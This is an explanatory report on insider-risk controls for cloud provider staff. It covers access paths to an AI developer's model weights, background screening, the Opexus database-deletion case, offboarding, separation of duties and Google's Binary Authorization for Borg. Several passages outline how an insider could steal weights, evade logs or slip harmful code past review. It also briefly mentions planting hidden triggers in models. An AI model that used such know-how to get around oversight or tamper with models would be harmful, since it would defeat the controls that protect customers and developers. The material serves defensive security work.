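# Insider-risk controls for cloud provider staff

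## Who can reach a customer's data inside a cloud provider

A cloud provider rents out computers that customers use over the internet to run programs and store data. The provider owns, houses and repairs the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google are the largest providers. Customers don't need their own machine rooms, but people they don't know look after their data. The provider's technicians replace failed disks, its engineers repair the software, and its support staff help when something breaks. Insider-risk controls are measures to limit what these staff can see, copy, change or destroy while they work.

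An insider here is anyone with legitimate access through work for the provider, whether as an employee, contractor or subcontractor. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also includes people who used to have access. Under either definition, the provider's payroll is a poor guide to how many insiders it has. Google, for example, keeps some of its servers in data centers that other companies run and uses outside vendors for some customer support.

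### What a provider runs and who works on it

Microsoft has separate teams for a cloud's physical operations (buildings and equipment) and its logical operations (software). On the physical side, data center technicians install and replace servers and network equipment and keep the power and cooling running. Few other employees go inside. At Google, only about one percent of staff get to visit a data center (Wong, 2020, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*).

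Each server, or host, usually serves several customers at once. A program called the hypervisor divides it into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that most instructions from a customer's program run directly on the processor. When the program attempts something that could affect the whole machine, the processor redirects the instruction to the hypervisor, which returns a permitted result. The hypervisor is fairly simple, but traditional hosts also run a full operating system beside it, in a specially privileged virtual machine, to handle disks and network cards and manage the other virtual machines. An engineer who can log in to that operating system has access to the layer beneath every customer's virtual machine on the server.

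The storage service spreads customers' files across many machines, so the engineers who run it look after a system that holds every customer's data. On Google's internal platform, services run under identities called production roles. While engineers are members of a role, they can read, write or delete the data it owns and run code with its authority, according to Google's account of how it protects production services.

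Two other systems, the control plane and the key service, each have their own engineers. The control plane creates, configures and deletes customers' resources. The key service generates and stores encryption keys, and encrypts or decrypts small pieces of data when other services request it. Customers rarely deal with any of these engineers and instead contact support staff, who work from tickets and usually see much less. For example, Google says that if a customer loses access to a bucket (a named container for files), support staff see low-sensitivity data such as the bucket's name.

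When provider staff reach a customer's data through internal tools, this is called administrative access. Google's *Overview of administrative access controls* gives the example of an employee who opens a customer's database with a support tool to diagnose a fault the customer reported. If the customer instead adds that employee as an ordinary user of its own project, the employee's access does not count as administrative access, and the customer should not expect the provider's controls on administrative access to cover it.

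Microsoft says that most logical operations run without human involvement and that engineers can resolve most support cases without accessing the platform. Google lists four reasons its staff may access customer data: support requests, outages or failed tools, legal demands from third parties, and its own reviews for fraud, abuse, security or compliance. Support tickets are the most common reason. These are the companies' own accounts, and customers have to take the frequencies largely on trust.

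### What encryption does and does not prevent

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use in the memory of a machine that is working on it. Ordinary processors need data in use to be unencrypted.

Large providers encrypt data at rest by default, usually with envelope encryption. The storage service encrypts the file with a data key. The key service then encrypts that data key with a second key, the key encryption key, which stays inside the key service. The storage service keeps the encrypted file together with the encrypted data key. To read the file, it sends the encrypted data key to the key service, receives the plain data key, and decrypts the file.

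Default encryption at rest protects data on a stolen disk, but it does little against a person who can act as the storage service, because the key service will decrypt for that service whenever it receives a valid request. Google owns and manages the default keys on its own infrastructure, and describes the purpose of this encryption as isolation from threats at the lower levels of storage, such as malicious disk firmware. Many customers probably take "encrypted" to mean broader protection than this.

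For more protection, a customer can use a customer-managed key, which the customer controls but the provider's systems store and use. Microsoft says that its employees cannot directly access such keys and that the key encryption key cannot leave the key service. Even if both statements are true, an insider who can make the key service perform a decryption could read data without taking the key. An external key reduces this risk because the provider's systems must send a request outside the provider each time they need it.

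Neither kind of key protects data while it is in use. Cohere, an AI company that sells hosted models, states in its *Security Model* that the infrastructure provider in a conventional service can read anything in host memory. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) point out in *Mind the Trust Gap* that messages to and from AI models, including what people type into a chatbot, are held as plain text in the cloud, where they can be inspected or stored. As a remedy, they test confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated in memory during processing.

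### An AI developer's weights

Suppose an AI developer stores a large trained model with a cloud provider. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The provider's storage service encrypts the file under a customer-managed key. To offer the model to the public, the developer rents virtual machines attached to accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A small program on each machine, the loader, fetches the file. The storage service obtains the data key, decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted connection. The loader holds the unencrypted weights in the host's memory and copies them to the accelerator, where they stay while the model is in service.

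Developers can restrict access to data more tightly. Anthropic has explored a loader that receives encrypted data and decrypts it only inside a protected environment, partly because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. The looser arrangement is the better starting point for working out what the provider's staff could reach if no other controls stopped them.

A trained model is a valuable target because a thief can serve it at negligible marginal cost, as *CloakLM* (2026) observes. The same weights remain unchanged across millions of requests, on rented accelerators and in shared data centers, so a thief has a long time to try to steal them. A thief can also strip out the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses. Some intruders may prefer to alter the model in place instead of stealing it. The *Trojans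 in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that an adversary with enough access could change a model's parameters or plant hidden triggers.

Six paths lead to the developer's weights.

| Path | Who has it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Support tool | Support staff, and engineers who take over a hard case | Names and settings; the plain weights too, if the tool can read contents through the storage service |
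| Storage administration | Engineers who run the storage service | The encrypted file, which they could also delete; the plain weights if they can act with the service's authority |
| Host login | Engineers who maintain the servers and hypervisor | Plain weights in host memory, users' prompts, and credentials for other systems |
| Software update | Developers and release engineers | Whatever the altered program handles, on every machine that runs it |
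| Key service | Engineers who run the key service | The means to decrypt the stored file, for someone who also has a copy of it; the power to disable the key |
| Physical access | Data center technicians, including those of outside companies | Disks holding encrypted weights; the ports and cables of running machines |

Host login and software update are the worst of these routes for the developer, because both lead to unencrypted weights without an attack on the encryption. The update route is also the easiest to overlook. Google lists it and administrative access as the two main ways into its production services. An engineer using this route changes a program that already handles the customer's file, and the provider's own systems deliver the change, so the engineer never has to open the file.

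Physical access often yields less than access through software. Microsoft's technicians may handle storage devices, but they do not have the encryption keys. Running machines are more vulnerable. Google notes that in a conventional data center with open racks, anyone on the floor can quickly plug a USB stick carrying malware into an exposed port and continue the attack through software.

### Who might misuse the access

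The same access path poses different risks depending on who uses it. Most harm requires no malice. A careless employee might ignore a security update, or mistype a command and delete the wrong disk. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter from a book by Google engineers, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask how many of the commands that engineers run manually during an outage could make it worse with a single typo. Careless employees don't hide what they do, and good tools prevent most of the damage.

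An opportunist is given access for legitimate work and later misuses it. *Understanding Adversaries*, by Adkins, Huska and Barnason, notes that UCLA Medical Center fired several hospital workers in 2008 for looking at patients' files, including those of celebrities. It also describes a man who lost his job for poor performance and then deleted 23 of his former employer's virtual servers. Employers can reduce misuse driven by this kind of curiosity or resentment by making discovery more likely or by removing access promptly.

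A determined thief plans how to avoid detection. Adkins and colleagues also describe the case of a General Electric engineer, indicted in April 2019, whom prosecutors accused of hiding proprietary files inside photographs and sending them to his own email account. A similar thief at a cloud provider would know which actions leave a record and might wait months for an outage that justifies a login. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but a theft could go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place.

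To steal customer data, criminals or an intelligence service may recruit an insider by bribing someone who already has access, or plant one by sending someone to apply for the job. Britain's National Protective Security Authority argues in its *Insider Risk Guidance* that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as organizations improve their defenses against outsiders. If so, a provider that strengthens its network security makes its staff more attractive targets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading AI developers have acknowledged that their current security does not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

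It can be hard to tell thieves from agents, even after an arrest. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors do not explain in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, so the public facts do not show whether he was a thief, an agent or neither. The charge has not been proved.

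An employee under state orders may be honest, loyal and mean no harm, so a background check for debts, lies and grievances may find nothing. The government gets access by legal order or by pressuring the provider or the employee. Private coercion works in much the same way. One scenario that Adkins and colleagues suggest for planning is a stranger threatening an engineer's family to get encryption keys.

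Finally, an outsider may use a stolen staff account. The outsider then appears in the provider's systems as the employee, with the employee's permissions. Google designs its controls on staff access to guard against account compromise as well as insider risk. Theft of a customer's account is a separate matter. *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) describes how criminals took data from at least 165 customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, using stolen log-ins to accounts that did not enforce a second proof of identity. Supervising Snowflake's own staff would not have prevented this, because the log-ins belonged to the customers.

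### Four controls and the paths they cover

All the controls build on least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Google denies its staff access to customer data by default and makes any access it grants temporary. Some designs go further. AWS, for example, states that its Nitro servers give operators no way to log in. Where people keep some access, providers rely on four main controls.

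Screening means checking a person's identity and background before granting access. It is relevant to all six paths because each begins with someone the provider has chosen to trust, but it has no effect on an outsider with a stolen account. For some customers, Google restricts data access to staff who meet set criteria for location and background checks.

Separation of duties divides a process among people so that no single person can complete and conceal a harmful act. It works best where one kind of access gives a thief only half of what he needs. The storage engineer has the encrypted weights and the key-service engineer has the means to decrypt them, so the provider should not let one person do both jobs. Technicians who handle disks should likewise have no access to keys, and the author of a software update should not be able to release it alone.

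Two-person control, which Google calls multi-party authorization, lets an action run only after a second authorized person approves it. It suits host logins, changes to the key service, and any support or storage command that reads or deletes a customer's files. Code review applies the same idea to software updates. The control guards against an insider acting alone or a single stolen account, but not against two colleagues working together or an approver who clicks without reading.

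Logged access means recording who reached what, when, and for what stated reason. It suits the support tool because a reviewer can compare each access with the ticket that supposedly required it. Host login is much harder to cover. Barrett and colleagues warn that a record of someone opening an interactive session shows little about what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. For physical access, the log comes from sensors that can detect an opened rack or a newly inserted device. Logs deter opportunists and help investigators identify a thief, but the weights may already be on another machine by the time anyone reads the logs.

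## Screening staff and withdrawing their access when they leave

A provider screens people before it gives them access. When they leave, it offboards them by closing their accounts and taking back their badges and equipment. Providers that sell to the US government do both under SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US standards agency, NIST. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, decides which of the catalog's personnel controls, numbered with the prefix PS, a provider must follow.

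NIST left blanks in many of these controls, such as how often to repeat a check or how quickly to close an account. FedRAMP used to fill in most of them, but announced in June 2026 that it would stop because providers were treating its minimum requirements as targets (*Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)*, FedRAMP, 2026). Providers that had to do something every 30 days aimed for 30 days, even if their commercial service might do it daily. Providers will now choose their own values and document them for FedRAMP and the agencies to review. The new rules become compulsory on January 1, 2027, though providers with an existing certification have until their first independent assessment completed after that date (FedRAMP, 2026). Customers will then know from a certificate that a provider has some time limit for closing accounts, but they will have to read the provider's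 documents to find out whether it is ten minutes or two days.

### The checks in order

Under PS-2, the provider first gives every position a risk level based on the damage someone in it could do, then sets screening criteria to match. An engineer who can log in to hosts should rate near the top, well above a support agent who sees only the names of buckets. If the provider rated a position too low, everyone hired into it since has had too light a check.

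NIST control PS-3 requires the provider to screen people before authorizing their access. It doesn't list the checks, but NIST's notes give background investigations as an example. FedRAMP likewise asks providers to describe their own screening. Employers usually confirm identity first, then search criminal records under that identity and verify past jobs and degrees.

The large providers publish outlines of how they screen staff. FundApps' *Third party vendors*, a page from a company that uses AWS, repeats AWS's statement that it runs criminal checks on employees as the law permits and in proportion to their position and access. Microsoft's published list of checks for its Azure cloud includes seven years of criminal and employment history for new staff in the United States, plus searches of sanctions and export-control lists. Microsoft repeats the criminal search every two years for staff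 who work on the cloud.

NIST offers a citizenship check as an optional addition to PS-3, but FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* does not require it for classes B, C or D. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) matches these classes to the former Low, Moderate and High levels. Providers need only document any nationality requirement for each type of account, or state that they have none. An agency that wants only US citizens in US offices must say so in its solicitation, which may raise the price. Staff who handle classified information also need a security clearance, which allows them to see secrets up to a certain level. A provider can sponsor someone for a clearance, but only a government can grant one, after its own investigation.

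New employees sign an access agreement under PS-6 before they get access. It covers confidentiality, acceptable use and conflicts of interest. The agreement won't stop someone intent on stealing data, but it makes it harder for employees who break the rules to claim they didn't know them.

PS-3 also requires repeat checks. FedRAMP used to require a new investigation every five years for top secret clearances and high-impact positions of public trust, and every ten years for secret clearances. It required none for low-risk jobs or most moderate-risk jobs. Some agencies have replaced the five- and ten-year reviews with continuous vetting, the ongoing monitoring of cleared staff.

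Finally, PS-5 requires providers to review a person's access when they change jobs. FedRAMP's earlier limit for starting this review was 24 hours, according to Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)*, a software company's copy of the rules. Transfers are easy to neglect because nobody has done anything wrong. But an engineer who moves from the storage service to the key service and keeps the old permissions has, without anyone's approval, access to both services that the provider meant to keep separate.

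| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Forged documents; details that don't match official records | A real identity that belongs to someone else |
| Criminal record | Convictions in the places and years searched | Older or foreign convictions; crimes that nobody prosecuted |
| Employment and education | Invented jobs and degrees; unexplained gaps | Misconduct that a former employer won't discuss |
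| Citizenship | Nationality | Loyalty; threats to relatives |
| Clearance investigation | Debts, foreign contacts, concealed history | Whatever changes afterwards |
| Repeat check | New convictions; new debts, if the check covers finances | Grievances; a secret approach from a thief or a state |

### Where screening fails

All later checks depend on first verifying the candidate's identity. A criminal search can show that a named person has no convictions, but not that the candidate is that person. North Korea has exploited this gap by placing IT workers in remote jobs under other people's identities, mainly to earn money for the state. KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 found out when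 the laptop it had sent him began loading malware.

Workers can also fake the location of their computer, which is the employer's other clue. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. According to the Justice Department, she kept the companies' laptops in her house so that people logging in from abroad appeared to be working in the United States.

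A provider can make this harder by inspecting documents face to face, taking fingerprints, and handing over the laptop in person. Data center technicians have to come in person anyway. Software and operations engineers are the staff a provider is most likely to hire without meeting, and they may have host logins and update rights that can be used to reach unencrypted weights.

Even when an applicant's identity is genuine, screening covers only their past, so it finds nothing on someone who has yet to commit a first offense. Someone who passes at 25 may be deep in debt at 35, or may have come to sympathize with another government, and a repeat criminal search will show neither. A clearance investigation is more thorough, but most commercial cloud staff don't need a clearance.

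The law limits how far back employers can look, but less than many of them seem to assume. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act bars screening companies from reporting arrests and most other adverse information after seven years. It exempts convictions, as well as checks for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which include most cloud engineering jobs. Some states, including California, apply a seven-year limit to convictions too. Elsewhere, when a criminal check covers only seven years, it is often because the employer chose to buy that package.

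European rules are tighter because the EU's data protection law allows companies to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. Amazon's *EU background checks* accordingly limits criminal checks to what is necessary for the job, depending on the position and the country. A customer whose data is accessible to engineers in several countries should therefore not assume that the provider has checked them all equally.

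Some insiders work for a subcontractor rather than the provider. PS-7 requires the provider to set personnel rules for outside companies and monitor whether they comply. According to First Advantage, a screening company, Amazon requires checks on vendors' workers who get a badge or access to its systems, and asks vendors to use one of its preferred screening companies. The vendor also has to report departures. If it dismisses someone on a Friday but doesn't tell the provider until Monday, the account stays open all weekend. Expiry dates help limit such delays. AWS ends data center access when the approved period runs out, even for people who still work there.

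There is little public evidence on whether screening predicts harm by insiders. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage and found that 30 percent of the insiders had been arrested before. They did not compare the saboteurs with colleagues who did no harm, so the figure can't show how much an arrest record raises the risk. It does suggest that most saboteurs would have passed a criminal check.

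Serious insider damage is rare, which makes it even harder to predict. If ten of a provider's 20,000 staff will one day do serious damage, a check that flags three of them and 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 1,000 harmless people. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. Screening is therefore a poor way to find future offenders among people without a relevant record. It is still worth doing to keep out people who have one, although it failed to do that at Opexus.

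### The Opexus case

Opexus is a Washington software company that hosts records for federal agencies and holds a FedRAMP certification. Agencies use its products to process freedom-of-information requests and manage audits and investigations. It is far smaller than AWS or Microsoft, but its engineers had the same kind of access to customers' data.

In 2023 and 2024, a federal contractor hired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, as engineers. Both had pleaded guilty in June 2015 to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into computers, including a government one. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Sohaib took passport and visa information from State Department systems while he was a contractor there. Muneeb, while a contractor for the Department of Homeland Security, hacked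 a cosmetics company and stole thousands of customers' credit card numbers. Sohaib was sentenced to two years in prison and Muneeb to three years and three months.

Opexus says both men passed seven-year background checks, as reported in CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*. Muneeb started work on about October 2, 2023, eight years after his sentencing, and Sohaib started the following March, so a seven-year search that counted from the plea or the sentence would have missed both convictions. A search that counted from release from prison would probably have found them, and a check of Muneeb's employment over the same seven years should have shown his time in prison. A web search would also have turned up the case, which the press had covered widely. CyberScoop notes that searches on the brothers' names readily brought up the details.

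Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. A ten-year check would have revealed the twins' 2015 convictions in 2023, but someone with the same convictions and no later offenses could pass it today. For a job with this much access, a provider would do better to search for computer crime and fraud as far back as the law allows.

Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that certain clearances would come through, and kept moving him from task to task when they didn't. If so, Opexus had him working on customers' systems before the vetting for some of that work was finished. His convictions came to light only when Opexus proposed him for work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC ran its own check, found the convictions and warned Opexus's security chief.

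Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and his connection to its private network at about 4:50 p.m. Five minutes later he tried to get in and failed. Muneeb tried at the same time and succeeded, because Opexus had not disabled his access, and he told his brother so.

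At 4:56 Muneeb opened an agency's database, blocked other users from changing it and gave the command to delete it. He deleted a Homeland Security production database at 4:58. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. An earlier count by Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, put the number at more than 30.

Some of the damage did not depend on the network. Between 6:22 and 6:28 Muneeb copied 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop to a USB drive. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a laptop owned by Homeland Security. On February 21 an accomplice wiped both brothers' company laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. When Muneeb drove to Texas on February 24, he still had an identity card issued by a government agency.

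Some of the misuse happened before the dismissal. On February 1, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's website. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and Muneeb used the password to read that person's email. Prosecutors said Muneeb had moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network to his own computers and used them to get into hundreds of email accounts. Closing his Opexus account on time would have saved the databases, but he would still have had the passwords he had already copied.

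Opexus's own investigation found that some data was permanently lost. Several agencies told people that information requests they submitted during a four-day period had been lost. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected a month of requests. Opexus told CyberScoop that it had not handled the dismissals appropriately and the people who hired the twins no longer worked at the company.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion of U.S. Government Databases* reported that a jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, and gave September 9 as his sentencing date. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists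 one sentencing hearing, on December 16, 2026, but does not specify which brother it is for.

### Cutting access at dismissal

PS-4 requires a provider to disable a departing person's access within a time the provider sets, revoke their credentials, recover company property, hold an exit interview and keep control of the files they managed. For people dismissed for cause, NIST adds that organizations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling the person. The Opexus case is a strong reason to do so when the person is an engineer who can delete customers' data.

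FedRAMP's former time limits would not have helped much. Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)* gives the Moderate-level limit as four hours, and myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, which covers Defense Department requirements, gives one hour. Muneeb did nearly all his deleting within an hour of losing his job, so Opexus could have met either limit and still lost the databases.

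Automation speeds up the withdrawal of access, and FedRAMP requires it for class D, the highest. AWS says it revokes data center access automatically when it terminates an employee's record in its personnel system. Someone still has to close the record at the right moment. If the personnel department does this after the dismissal meeting, the software will cut access too late.

For a dismissal that might turn hostile, the order should be roughly this:

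1. List everything the person can use, including shared passwords, customers' devices and cards, and accounts at other companies. If two people who might help each other are leaving, treat them as one case. Copy the relevant logs to a system neither can reach.
2. Just before the meeting, disable the main account and network connection, end any open sessions, and revoke credentials for databases and production systems. Disabling an account does not always disconnect someone who is already logged in.
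3. Have a second member of staff confirm that the access is gone, separately for each person. Only then start the meeting.
4. Lock the laptop remotely during the meeting, without erasing it, since it may hold evidence. This is the step that protects files already stored on it.
5. Change every shared password the person knew, and tell customers and vendors to cancel whatever they issued.
6. Collect the equipment and badges, then review what the person did in the preceding weeks.

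If staff share a login, disabling a former employee's personal account may not remove their access. After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to reach the databases. The FBI widened its investigation to find out whether he was right.

In February 2026 Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), asked Opexus in a letter why it had not cut the brothers' access immediately and what safeguards it had to limit the deletion or theft of data. Better offboarding addresses only the first question, because Muneeb had the same access while he was employed and could have deleted the databases on any working day.

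## Dividing duties so that no one person controls a whole process

A provider can limit what current staff can do by separating duties so that no one person's job provides all the access needed for a harmful act. Unlike two-person control, this doesn't depend on a colleague's approval. An engineer who manages keys, for example, has no command for copying customers' files.

### Where the rule comes from

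Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles of secure design. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or organizations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

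In those examples, two people act together at a single step. Offices had long used another version, in which different people do consecutive parts of a job. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example of a company buying goods, separate employees authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. An employee who did all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson also proposed that whoever writes or certifies a program for handling a company's records should not run it on the real ones. Cloud providers apply much the same rule when they stop developers from releasing their own code.

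Control AC-5 in NIST's catalog requires the provider to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to match. NIST's notes add that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, and that conflicts between duties can span several systems. NIST expects the control to reduce only the risk of abuse "without collusion".

FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* applies AC-5 to classes C and D but not to class B, and does not require assessors to check it every year. A provider in class C or D should still have a documented list of conflicting duties. Customers would benefit from asking for this list, since it shows which combinations the provider has considered.

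### Finding the duties that conflict

Barrett and colleagues suggest that engineers imagine wanting to do something evil to their own organization, then ask what they could do, whether anyone would detect it, and whether they could cover their tracks. Writing the answers as a series of steps shows which duties the act requires.

Take the AI developer's weights, stored under a customer-managed key. An insider who wanted to steal the stored file would have to:

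1. get permission to read the developer's storage;
2. copy the encrypted file, with its encrypted data key, to a machine he controls;
3. have the key service decrypt the data key;
4. delete or explain away the records of the first three steps.

An insider who used a software update instead would have to write a change that makes the storage service copy the weights whenever it decrypts them, release the change, collect the copy and hide the evidence. Together the two plans involve six duties, and the matrix below shows which duties one person may hold at the same time.

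| May one person do both? | Writing code | Releasing code | Handling storage | Holding keys | Granting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Releasing code** | No | | | | |
| **Handling storage** | Yes | Yes | | | |
| **Holding keys** | Yes | Yes | No | | |
| **Granting access** | No | No | No | No | |
| **Keeping logs** | No | No | No | No | No |

The bottom two rows are all "No" because someone who grants access can give himself whatever he lacks, and someone who keeps the logs can erase the evidence of anything else he does. Providers can allow the four "Yes" combinations only if nobody can release unreviewed code. A storage engineer who could put his own change into the key service would effectively hold the keys. He might not even need to change the key service, because it already decrypts files for the storage service. If he can run his own code as the storage service, he can get the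 unencrypted weights without help from the key team.

Dividing duties does little to prevent harmful acts that take only one step. An engineer who logs in to a host can read the weights directly from memory, so the provider has to require someone else's approval for the login or remove it altogether. Deletion can also be a single step, as it was for Muneeb Akhter at Opexus, but a provider can split it by giving one team control of the live data and another team control of the backups.

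### How AWS and Microsoft divide the work

AWS says that separate teams operate its access control and access monitoring systems, which it deliberately keeps independent. This is the "granting access" and "keeping logs" pair from the matrix. Programs on each host quickly send activity records to a central log run by the security team, and stopping one of these programs triggers an alert. An engineer who switched off logging on a host would therefore alert people outside their team. AWS also says it has no shared team accounts. Shared accounts would undermine this separation, because a single login may combine duties that the provider has assigned to different people.

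Microsoft separates physical from logical operations, but technicians who need logical access to its systems can get it, limited to the operations they have to perform. That may be harmless, for instance if a technician only needs to run a hardware test, but Microsoft does not list the operations. A customer who relies on this separation should ask what they are and, in particular, whether any could expose a key or the memory of a running machine.

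### How Google controls what software runs

Code review alone does not separate the person who writes a program from the person who releases it, because an engineer may still be able to build a different version on his own laptop and deploy that. Google addresses this with a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is the internal system that starts and manages programs on Google's machines. Google (2019) published the design and has since put its main ideas into an open specification, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), that other organizations can follow.

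According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a change to a service such as storage normally goes through these steps:

1. **Review.** An engineer proposes a change to the source code. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the owners of the system must agree.
2. **Build.** An isolated build system, which the engineers who start builds cannot tamper with, turns the source code into a program. It also issues a signed certificate, called provenance, that lists the source files, the build settings and a hash of the finished program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
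3. **Packaging.** The program goes into a container image, a package that engineers replace as a whole and do not edit. A configuration file sets how the program will run, and changes to that file need review too.
4. **Request.** Someone responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program under the service's identity. That identity carries the permissions to reach customers' data.
5. **Check.** Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the program and its configuration meet the service's policy. If they do, the controller starts the program and gives it the cryptographic credentials that prove its identity to other services. If they don't, the program does not start, even when the person asking has the right to deploy it.
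6. **Recheck.** At least once a day, BAB compares programs already started with the current policy and notifies the service's owners of any that break it.

The credentials in the fifth step protect the weights, because a program without them cannot pose as the storage service and get the file decrypted.

The insider might try to get around this. A program built on his laptop has no valid provenance. If he uses the official build system on a private copy of the code, the provenance shows the wrong source. If he alters the finished program, its hash no longer matches. He might leave the program alone and start it with a setting that writes customers' data to a debugging file, but BAB requires review for settings too. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes most of these tricks and one more, editing the policy so that it accepts the bad program. At Google, a policy change is a code change that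 needs review.

When code changes need a second engineer's approval, an insider's best remaining option is to get the harmful change approved. He can recruit a colleague, or disguise the change as an innocent mistake that a busy reviewer won't catch. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* places collusion between two trusted people outside the specification's scope. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) guarantees that a second engineer approved the code, but the protection depends on how well that engineer reviewed it.

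The highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements calls for agreement from two trusted persons. SLSA defines these as humans, so an automated reviewer does not count. Both must approve the final version, because otherwise an author could get clean code approved and then add to it. SLSA lets organizations permanently exempt "trusted robots", such as tools that update outside libraries, from two-person review, provided no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. An auditor should ask for the list of exempt robots and find out who can change each one.

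These controls are weaker for code written outside Google. Google checks that an imported change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it often can't apply its own review rules to every change outside developers make. Harmful code in an open-source library could therefore pass every step above.

BAB also has an emergency flag that lets staff run unreviewed code. The developer must give a reason, and BAB records a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. A thief may still have time to copy a file before anyone reads the alert. Google says that with its strictest settings, nobody can reach its most critical services alone, even in an emergency, except to regain access after a lockout.

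### Which workloads run without the check

Google says only that "the majority" of its production workloads, including the most security-critical ones, run reviewed and verifiably built software under Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Every Borg service must have a policy, but the policy can be weak. For a service with no access to sensitive data, the policy may only require traceable source code, or may turn BAB off. In rare cases, a service that handles sensitive data can get an approved exception. Service owners can also, with a justification, opt out of the check at deployment and rely on the daily check, which notifies them after the program has started.

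Code that runs without BAB is usually experimental or in early development. Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit iterative machine learning development, for which it uses unspecified "alternative controls". An AI developer that copied Google's design to protect its own model weights would run into this problem immediately, because its researchers change code many times a day and need the weights to test it.

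Unreviewed programs can endanger reviewed ones on the same machine. By default, Borg separates programs with the operating system's ordinary boundaries, which are weaker than those between virtual machines. An insider could run an unreviewed program, exploit a flaw in the operating system and take control of everything else on that machine. To reduce this risk, Google sorts workloads into four classes by sensitivity and tries to run them on separate groups of machines, with the most critical class always on its own group.

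Other organizations can introduce such checks in stages. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, recommend starting in a mode that only records what the checks would have blocked, then requiring a signature from the official build system, and adding further checks later. They also favor a central team that controls the path to production, which makes the rules easier to enforce but gives that team power over every release. They advise keeping the policy, the list of approved signers and the signatures in separate projects, but this helps only if different people administer the projects.

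### How separation decays, and how to detect it

A provider can divide duties well and still lose that separation within a few years without anyone deciding to end it. The remedy is an access review, a periodic check of whether people still need their permissions. NIST's control AC-6(7) requires these reviews but lets the provider choose which roles or groups of users they cover. FedRAMP applies the control to classes C and D but doesn't specify how often reviews must happen.

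Many reviews check one system at a time, which hides the most important conflicts. The storage manager confirms that an engineer has a legitimate storage permission, the key manager confirms a legitimate key permission, and neither notices that it is the same engineer. A useful review first collects each person's permissions from every system into one list, then compares that list with the conflict matrix.

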